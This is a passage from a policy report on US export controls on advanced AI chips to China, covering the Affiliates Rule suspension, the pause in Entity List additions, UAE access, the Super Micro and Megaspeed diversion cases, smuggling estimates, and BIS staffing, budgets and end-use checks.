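The rule adds together the stakes that listed companies hold in another company. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30 and 20 percent of a third, which together meet the threshold. The restrictions also apply through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, and the second owns half of a third, the rule covers the third as well, although the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter. Control without ownership does not count, so a listed company's 40 percent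 stake does not meet the threshold even if that company appoints the whole board. US companies are exempt whoever owns them.

The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks. On November 1, 2025, the White House announced a one-year suspension of the rule as part of a deal with China, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*. China in turn suspended its restrictions on rare-earth mineral exports. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, "absent a future extension". Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* interpreted that wording as a sign that the rule might remain a bargaining tool.

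On November 9, 2026, the day the suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end, BIS published an extension to January 10, 2027, the same date to which Washington and Beijing had extended their trade truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason and did not consider the public comments on the rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that the rule's text is unchanged and that its requirements will return when the extension ends unless BIS acts again.

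Warren objects that the suspension lets listed companies get around the controls through firms they partly own. The government did get something of value in return, since American weapons makers depend heavily on Chinese rare earths. The suspension also loosened controls on AI chips less than it appears to, because a Chinese-owned subsidiary already needs a license for an H100 under the headquarters rule, wherever it operates and whether or not its parent is listed. The suspension matters more for items that BIS controls lightly, such as much chip-design software, and for affiliates of listed companies headquartered outside the D:5 countries. For example, the headquarters rule does not cover a Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Singapore company.

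### The pause in Entity List additions

With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS would have had to list subsidiaries one by one, but it added no entries between October 9, 2025, and November 23, 2026, when it listed Megaspeed and six related companies. It had added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023.

Reuters reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the United States was holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 companies that officials had judged to be security risks. Warren cites this report in her letter, writing in one passage that BIS refused to add the companies and in another that the Trump administration blocked BIS from adding them. She asked Lutnick and Kessler whether BIS had refused, and whether the committee that proposes new entries still met regularly.

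Neither BIS nor the White House seems to have explained the pause publicly. The timing suggests a link to the trade talks, because the last additions came about three weeks before the White House announced its deal with China. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that BIS also removed several entries for China from the list in the week it suspended the rule. New listings could have given Beijing a reason to restrict rare earths again. That would be an understandable reason for delay, but it would also mean that trade policy kept companies off a security list.

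Warren argues that the list needs constant updating because listed companies replace themselves with shell companies. The pause also affected the H200 policy. An exporter applying to sell H200s must confirm that no listed company takes part in the transaction or will have remote access to the chips. As long as DeepSeek is unlisted, that condition does not stop it from buying licensed H200s or renting them from Alibaba. If BIS listed DeepSeek, an exporter could no longer give that confirmation, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

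### License-free chips for the United Arab Emirates

In July 2026, BIS gave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) A:5 status, which would normally have ended the license requirement for advanced chips. BIS wrote a special provision to keep the requirement, with exceptions for recipients on an approved list. The list covers UAE government agencies (including the armed forces), the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and its cloud business Core42. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, it also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

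BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's role as a military partner, including in the recent American operation against Iran, and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the agency also called the country a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and noted that BIS has an export control officer there. According to Morgan Lewis, the two countries plan a group of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi under their cooperation agreement. The centers would draw five gigawatts, starting with one.

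Warren objects that G42 received this access despite reported concerns that technology sent to the UAE could end up in China. She also points out that Emirati officials and entities had earlier invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. In her letter, she links these investments to the rule by their timing.

Approved companies must still follow the controls on how they use the chips and whom they serve, so G42 may not pass the chips to a listed company. But under a license, BIS could have reviewed each order in advance, limited its size and attached conditions on renting. For approved companies, it now has to detect violations after the chips arrive. BIS expects the whole change to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year.

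The approval of G42 and Core42 is temporary. To keep it after April 6, 2027, they must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply to BIS, which would weigh their compliance record. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS has not defined "become U.S. companies." If a new parent company registered in Delaware is enough, the two could meet the condition with little change in who runs the data centers in Abu Dhabi.

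## How controlled chips are diverted

Chips that BIS lets a seller ship to Malaysia without a license can still end up in China. This diversion, unlike renting chips, gives the Chinese customer the hardware itself.

The EAR already forbid diverting controlled chips to China through third countries. A shipment that only passes through Malaysia on its way to China counts as an export to China from the start. If the Malaysian buyer decides later to sell the servers to a Chinese company, that sale is an unlicensed reexport. BIS therefore doesn't need more authority to prohibit diversion, but it seldom sees what happens to a server after delivery. It also rarely has a case against a seller that had no reason to know of the plan, so people who divert chips put a lot of work into paperwork that makes the sale look legitimate.

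### The usual route

Most schemes that prosecutors have described use a company in a country that American sellers could supply without a license, often Malaysia or Singapore. A broker with customers in China sets the company up or recruits it. The company orders servers in its own name and tells the seller in writing that it will use them itself. The seller checks the name against the Entity List, finds nothing and ships. Once the servers arrive, a freight company repacks them and sends them to Hong Kong or mainland China. According to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, the goods often pass through several countries and front companies, with doctored export papers and false labels.

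In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. The Justice Department has also charged four people in Florida over exports allegedly made from September 2023 to November 2025. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. Prosecutors allege that he used false end-user paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for using 5G networks to authorize chips, notes that investigators reconstructed the two California cases months or years later from shipping and payment records.

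Several other parties handle the servers or the money along the way, and each could notice something.

| Stage | Who could notice | What would look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Server maker | The buyer orders more servers than it has space or electricity for |
| Chip supply | Nvidia | A little-known customer takes a large share of a server maker's chips |
| Payment | Banks | Money for a Malaysian order comes from China |
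| Repacking | Freight company | The customer wants unmarked boxes instead of the maker's own |
| Reshipment | Customs officers in the transit country | Heavy, expensive goods leave under a vague description |
| Storage | Auditors and BIS inspectors | Serial numbers do not match, or the machines do not run |
| Repair | Nvidia and the server maker | Nobody asks for support, or a request comes from the wrong country |

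Only the server maker, Nvidia and perhaps a bank can notice signs of diversion before the servers leave the factory, and the first two lose a sale if they act on them. Freight companies usually don't know what the buyer promised the seller. Customs officers in the transit country enforce their own government's rules, which may allow the reshipment.

### The Super Micro case

In the largest case so far, the seller's compliance staff noticed problems. The seller was Super Micro Computer, a San Jose company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment, *United States v. Liaw*, charging three people connected with the company with conspiring to violate ECRA, smuggle goods and defraud the government. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office,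 and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers with Nvidia chips. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. According to prosecutors, a logistics company then put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, and false documents presented Company-1 as the user so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

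Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the rest went to China, but give no figure for those servers. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. Epoch AI accounts for the uncertainty by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers were diverted.

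The orders grew quickly. In the quarter that ended in June 2024, Company-1 brought Super Micro about $99.7 million and was its eleventh most profitable customer, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. A year later, servers worth five times as much allegedly went to China within a few weeks. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that 5% of what Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from the front company.

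Epoch AI estimates that the customer bought around 80,000 chips. An eight-chip Nvidia server draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts, so running them all would take 100 to 140 megawatts, the output of a small power station. That power requirement might have raised questions about the customer, which could have shown its facilities to a visitor if it had that much capacity.

Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. The defendants allegedly pressured staff to release the servers. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-center space.

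The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to fool inspectors. Super Micro's auditors saw some of them in a rented warehouse in August 2025. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and fix them to the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China.

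A seller's controls are normally meant to catch dishonest customers. If the allegations are true, Super Micro's staff also had to contend with a founder and board member who was helping the customer. The case would therefore be weak evidence of how well such controls work at a seller whose managers support them.

Liaw's messages, quoted from the indictment in Fortune (2026), suggest he was watching the rules closely. He offered an executive a batch of B200s by February and added, "Let us run fast before May 13!" The date probably refers to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for Southeast Asia from mid-May. The $510 million of servers also moved in the weeks around that deadline. If this reading is right, the alleged smugglers expected a license requirement for the transit country to hinder them, which supports BIS's decision in November 2026 to impose one on four Southeast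 Asian countries. In March the executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was "very concerned". Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders.

Sun and Liaw both initially pleaded not guilty, and a judge released Liaw on $5 million bail, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. On October 8, 2026, Sun changed his plea and admitted four counts, including conspiring to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court will sentence him on September 8, 2027. Chang had not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty, according to 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*.

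Sun's plea strengthens the government's account of how the servers moved and how the group hid them. It does not settle what Liaw knew, which a jury will not consider before March 2027. The trial was due to start in November 2026, but *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the court postponed it after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the company's response might produce documents useful to the defense.

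Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) describes the company as a victim of "elaborate schemes" that also deceived its compliance team. Super Micro has cut ties with all three men and announced in August that an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged arrangement.

### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is much weaker. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged it, and no public record shows its chips arriving in China. The evidence consists of a very large number of chips, some of which investigators and reporters cannot locate, and a major Chinese customer.

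Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding and November 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The remaining 50,000 could be in China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

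| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Megaspeed starts business in Singapore |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | US agents make a site check with Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg reports on possible illegal transfers, and Megaspeed denies them |
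| October 29, 2026 | The New York Times reports allegations about a former Megaspeed executive |
| November 17, 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish an account of the investigation |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List |

Megaspeed says it has broken no law. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes a statement of December 23, 2025, in which the company claims that six months of inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia has also called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". But it had decided in June 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed, which suggests that it still had doubts. BIS evidently did not regard the inspections as clearing the company.

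Whether Megaspeed broke the rules depends on what happened to the missing chips and on who owns the company. If it shipped the chips to China, it needed a license. If it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese company, it generally needed none before November 2026, unless it had bought them on that company's behalf. Under the headquarters rule, a Chinese ultimate parent would have made a license necessary for every advanced chip Megaspeed received. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China but did not establish that a Chinese parent controls the company.

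Internal records that Reuters described on December 1, 2026, are mainly relevant to whether Megaspeed bought chips on behalf of a Chinese company. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest transactions involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One entry records a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power, not to sell machines. Reuters could not tell from the records who ultimately used the computing power, and found nothing in them showing that hardware reached China.

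The deposit and the order both work out at about $3.45 million per system, which looks like the price of a full rack rather than a single server. Because the two figures match, Alibaba's subsidiary appears to have paid roughly the whole cost of the machines in advance. A tenant who pays for the equipment before it arrives is hard to distinguish from a buyer, so BIS could argue that Megaspeed acquired the chips "for" Alibaba. Megaspeed could answer that Apex never owned the systems and that the deposit was refundable.

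The records also show purchases from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List since 2023. A sale from Nvidia to Aivres inside the United States is not an export, so Inspur's listing would not ordinarily have prevented it. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to the company. Inspur and Aivres did not respond to Reuters.

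BIS also put Apex on the Entity List on November 23. Alibaba disputes the listing and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. It had already called "groundless" a New York Times report about Megaspeed's work for it and a laboratory it co-founded that has ties to the Chinese military (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*).

### Why the listing took so long

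Seventeen months passed between the June 2025 site check and Megaspeed's listing. The dates for the investigation come from a joint statement by Commerce and Justice, summarized by MeriTalk. The Justice Department led the criminal investigation after the check. Prosecutors sometimes prefer to delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew about the investigation because agents had interviewed one of its executives. The wider pause in Entity List additions cannot explain the whole delay either, because it began only in October 2025. BIS did not need a conviction to list the company. According to Raj, in *Explained*, it justified the listing by the risk of diversion to unauthorized buyers or uses, and its officials had been investigating that risk since 2024.

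Political attention probably determined when BIS listed Megaspeed. The October 2026 reports concerned a former Megaspeed executive's alleged links to Chinese intelligence and her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. China called the spying allegation groundless, and the attorney general said that investigators had reached no conclusion on it, but the reports still caused a public scandal. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Commerce that it had delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the company was still unlisted. BIS listed it within four weeks of the first report. Senator Pete Ricketts wrote that the Department of Commerce "still needs to explain" the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*. Democratic lawmakers are looking into whether Nvidia influenced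 the investigation.

Until the listing, the main obstacle to new purchases was Nvidia's "no sell" decision, which bound only Nvidia. The listing applies to every supplier of US-controlled items, but it does nothing about the chips Megaspeed already has, wherever they are.

### The market inside China

Chinese law does not prohibit selling restricted Nvidia chips once they are in China, so dealers can advertise them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25. The New York Times found a similar number that year. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

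The market for smuggled chips grew in 2025, after Washington restricted the H20 that April and Chinese companies lost their main lawful source of Nvidia chips. The Financial Times estimated that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in the following three months. One dealer, known as Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of them. The B200, which BIS had never allowed into China, was the easiest to get. Epoch AI, which collected these reports, estimates that smuggled chips sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one of its cases, about 2,000 chips with a list value of $50 million sold for $103 million, a markup large enough to pay for brokers, false documents and empty warehouses.

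Nvidia argues that diversion is not worthwhile for long, because smuggled servers get no official support or software updates (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*). Buyers evidently think the chips are worth the premium anyway. The lack of support probably matters much more to a company running thousands of chips together, where parts fail constantly, than to a laboratory with one or two servers.

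C4ADS used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The institutions bundled the chips into much larger contracts with suppliers that lacked credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. ServerNews also cites reports that four universities linked to China's armed forces obtained restricted Super Micro servers. Such buyers may be on the Entity List, but the listing affects only sellers who follow US law, and a Chinese dealer with chips already in the country has little reason to comply.

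C4ADS also used trade data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, far less than the shipments in the Super Micro case. Such records can prove that a route exists, but they are a poor measure of volume, because C4ADS could count only chips named in the paperwork and smugglers have a strong incentive to omit the name.

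### How many chips

Three groups of researchers have estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China. The table gives each group's central estimate in H100-equivalents and the range it considers 90 percent likely to contain the true number.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None given | None given |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
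| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The first row is Epoch AI's conversion of an estimate of about 140,000 chips. CNAS assumed that roughly a third were A100s, an older and weaker model, while ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 as H100s or near equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were the more powerful Blackwells.

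Epoch AI based its estimate on twelve alleged cases, which together involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion. The central estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.1 million without the discounts.

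The assumed detection rate comes from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI considers any rate from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and a 10 percent rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent rate.

For its other calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000. The two results are reasonably close, but the range for the second, 230,000 to 2.3 million, is so wide that they were unlikely to disagree. The agreement among the three groups is also weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI's model of the dealers borrows much of the CNAS method.

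Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in known cases, or nearly 90 percent. If the missing Megaspeed chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the total would fall by about 40 percent. New cases can also change the numbers substantially. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment.

Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, told The Economist that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's AI training capacity in 2024. The Economist also noted that Singapore accounted for nearly 18 percent of Nvidia's sales, although the city has few users of such chips. That is weak evidence of smuggling, because many companies have Nvidia bill them in Singapore for chips that go elsewhere.

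The Earthmade arrest came five months after Epoch AI published its list of cases, which total nearly $5 billion. The Earthmade case, at more than $300 million, would add about 6 percent to that total.

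## Staff, budgets and inspections abroad

Somebody usually has to visit a site to find out whether a server is still where the buyer said it would be. BIS calls such a visit an end-use check. In mid-2026 it had 25 enforcement officials abroad to make most of these visits, and they had to cover machine tools, aircraft parts and every other export under BIS's rules as well as AI chips.

### How an end-use check works

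When a company applies for an export license, an officer can do a pre-license check to find out whether the buyer is what it claims to be. After goods arrive, an officer can do a post-shipment verification to look for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Chips bound for Malaysia generally needed no license that year, so there was no application to prompt a pre-license check. Most have needed one since November 2026, so BIS can now send someone to a proposed data center in Johor before the chips leave.

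*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes how the bureau checks exported goods abroad. Specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. When they pick a shipment to check, they notify an export control officer, usually one at a US embassy or consulate in the region. The officer visits the buyer to check that the goods are there and being used as intended. A specialist then proposes one of three ratings, which a supervisor reviews.

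| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The user has the item and is following the license and the rules | Send the result to a supervisor within 10 days |
| Unfavorable | Signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Send the result within 5 days, open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish, for instance because the user refused access or nobody could find the goods | Send the result within 5 days and put the company on the watch list |

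BIS uses the watch list to screen later license applications. The list therefore helps less against a buyer that does not need a license.

US officers have no right to enter a foreign warehouse. The buyer has to consent, and the host government has to tolerate the visit or take part in it. In 2025, for example, US agents visited Megaspeed's premises with the Singaporean authorities. BIS announced in October 2022 that if a government prevented a visit for 60 days, it would start putting the company on its Unverified List, whose members cannot receive goods under license exceptions. After another 60 days it would start moving the company to the Entity List. The penalty falls on the company because BIS has little direct power over a foreign government. The threat was probably weaker from October 2025 to November 2026, when BIS was adding no one to the Entity List.

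### What an officer can and cannot see

Visits work well for simple checks, such as confirming that an address exists, that the building has enough power and cooling for the machines, and that serial numbers match the export papers. A visit to the street address Cadence had on file for its military customer in Changsha would have shown that the address did not exist.

Large sites are harder to inspect. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case bought around 80,000 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, which would fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. An officer who spent one minute on each server would need about four working weeks to see them all, so officers have to sample. Checking serial numbers alone is a weak test, since prosecutors say the group in that case moved real labels onto dummy servers before a Commerce Department inspection. An officer could learn more by picking machines at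 random and having the operator switch them on, because the identity of recent Nvidia chips can be verified electronically. Even if a site passes, the operator could ship the servers to China the following week.

A visit reveals much less about who is using the chips. An officer can count the Japanese owner's 2,000 H100s in Osaka, but they look the same whether the Hangzhou company rents 500 of them, which the owner may allow without a license, or 800, which would exceed the November rule's threshold. To find out, the officer would have to read contracts, invoices and login records. Even those would show only the name on the account, which might belong to a front company. An operator can therefore pass an inspection for diversion while breaking the rule on remote access.

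### What the auditors found

The inspector general's staff examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. They checked BIS's case system to see whether each visit had taken place and whether anyone had followed up, and they interviewed the people responsible. China and Hong Kong received about 9.35 million American exports in that period, or about 14,600 for every verification.

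| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

This ratio makes BIS look more negligent than it was, because most of the shipments in the export figures were not sensitive, and nobody needs to inspect ordinary goods such as soybeans. A better measure would be the share of sensitive shipments that BIS checked, but the auditors do not give it. The number jumped in 2023, possibly because BIS had recently threatened to list companies whose governments blocked visits, or because China was lifting its pandemic restrictions.

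The unfinished checks among the 642 verifications are more damaging, because BIS had chosen these shipments itself. Of the 642, 99 were still open months or years later. Nobody had made the visit in 23 of those 99, which involved goods worth $1.75 million. BIS had the auditors black out what the goods were, so the public cannot tell whether any were AI chips. At $25,000 each, $1.75 million would buy only about 70 advanced chips.

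In most of the other 76 cases an officer had made the visit, but no specialist had rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. Half of these files had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years. Because of the delay, staff failed to open an investigation in five cases and left Chinese companies off the watch list in 13. BIS has since corrected these omissions. Its managers learned of the backlog only when the auditors told them, partly because the case system cannot send reminders and supervisors have to look up each file by hand. BIS intends to replace the system.

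The auditors concluded that BIS had not done enough to enforce its controls on exports to China and Hong Kong. BIS accepted both recommendations, to monitor open checks routinely and to report regularly to the head of enforcement. It objected to the wording of the conclusion because the audit covered only one part of its work. The objection is fair, since the auditors did not examine prosecutions, cargo detentions or licensing. BIS also blamed weaknesses left by "the last administration". That is only partly right, because the audit period begins in October 2019, during Trump's first term.

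The audit bears only indirectly on AI chips. BIS did not control them until October 2022, three years into the period the audit covers, and the known smuggling cases mostly involve goods that were supposed to stay in Malaysia or Singapore, which the auditors did not examine. The findings matter more for the H200 policy, because BIS would have to check on Chinese buyers through the same officers and case system.

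The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's earlier *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covered Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, suggests that the problems were not confined to China. The auditors found weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments, recorded and rated the results, and completed action against suspected violators. BIS agreed with four of their six recommendations.

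BIS increased the number of checks to 1,840 in fiscal 2025, from 1,509 in fiscal 2023 and 1,033 in fiscal 2013. BIS officers at embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of these, or some 1,620. If there were 25 officers throughout the year, each made an average of about 65 visits, just over one a week. Spread evenly, the 1,840 checks would come to 25 per country.

### Staff

In *Export Controls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared BIS's staff with its workload. Funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications and technology supply chains from foreign adversaries, a separate task from export controls. Enforcement also grew, but the unit that handles license applications did not.

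| | Fiscal 2013 | Latest year in GAO's comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) | +53% |
| Positions in the licensing unit | 217 | 218 (2024) | Less than 1% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023) | +46% |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 171 | 247 (2024) | +44% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 (2023) | +151% |

The enforcement unit's staff roughly kept pace with the number of checks, but its investigators also had to handle the new controls on Russia and on advanced chips. In the licensing unit, applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan. The bureau last made one in 2016 and did not mention it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

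About 9 percent of BIS positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, leaving roughly 533 employees. BIS then lost 101 people, or 19 percent, according to federal personnel figures in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. The loss of about 20 percent given in Senator Warren's letter is for the whole Commerce Department.

Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the licensing unit had left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licenses and at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with BIS's operations said that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July.

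Enforcement appeared to be in a better position by fiscal 2026, when the unit had 299 positions. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July 14 testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) nonetheless said that the unit's resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked Congress for 669 positions in fiscal 2027 and for 65 enforcement officials abroad instead of 25. Under his request, the enforcement budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million.

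The request seems to put most of the new people into investigations. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* lists 290 agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) mentions 57 analysts, who account for the rest of the 370 additional positions. If 65 officials abroad worked at the 2025 pace, they could make about 4,200 visits a year. The analysts matter too, because the auditors found that files were piling up at headquarters after the visits.

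Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would bring in three to ten times their cost in fines. This may be true of cases against American manufacturers, whose assets the government can reach. A front company in Malaysia that disappears after a few shipments will not pay anything. If the agency judged its agents by revenue, it would have little reason to send them after such companies, although they might stop the most chips there.

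### What Congress has granted

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. This was 23 percent more than the year before, and most of the increase was for new enforcement jobs. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $450 million for BIS. The House Appropriations Committee included the full amount in its bill, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), provides $414.2 million.

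Neither proposal is law. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that a stopgap measure funds the government at roughly fiscal 2026 levels until December 11, and that the Senate has passed none of the twelve regular spending bills for fiscal 2027. Senator Patty Murray, who will lead the Senate's appropriators from January, has called for another short stopgap. BIS therefore entered the first months of the November rule with about half the budget it requested.

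Committee leaders in both parties seem willing to spend far more on BIS, but disagreements over other matters, such as the war with Iran, are holding up the money. Even full funding would take time to show results, because BIS would have to recruit and train investigators and get host governments to accept 40 more officials at US missions.

### Waiting for a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs staff to read license applications before it can attach conditions or visit buyers ahead of approval. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days. BIS says this was about the same as the 60 days in 2024 and below the 90-day benchmark set by law, despite a 43-day government shutdown. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren compares the 62 days with 38 days in 2023. She adds that BIS processed 20 percent fewer applications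 than in an average year from 2019 to 2023.

These figures are compatible. The average wait grew by 24 days between 2023 and 2025, and 22 of those days were added by the end of 2024, before the present administration took office. But the administration did not speed up the process, even though the number of applications fell by 15 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to the person familiar with BIS who spoke to Bloomberg.

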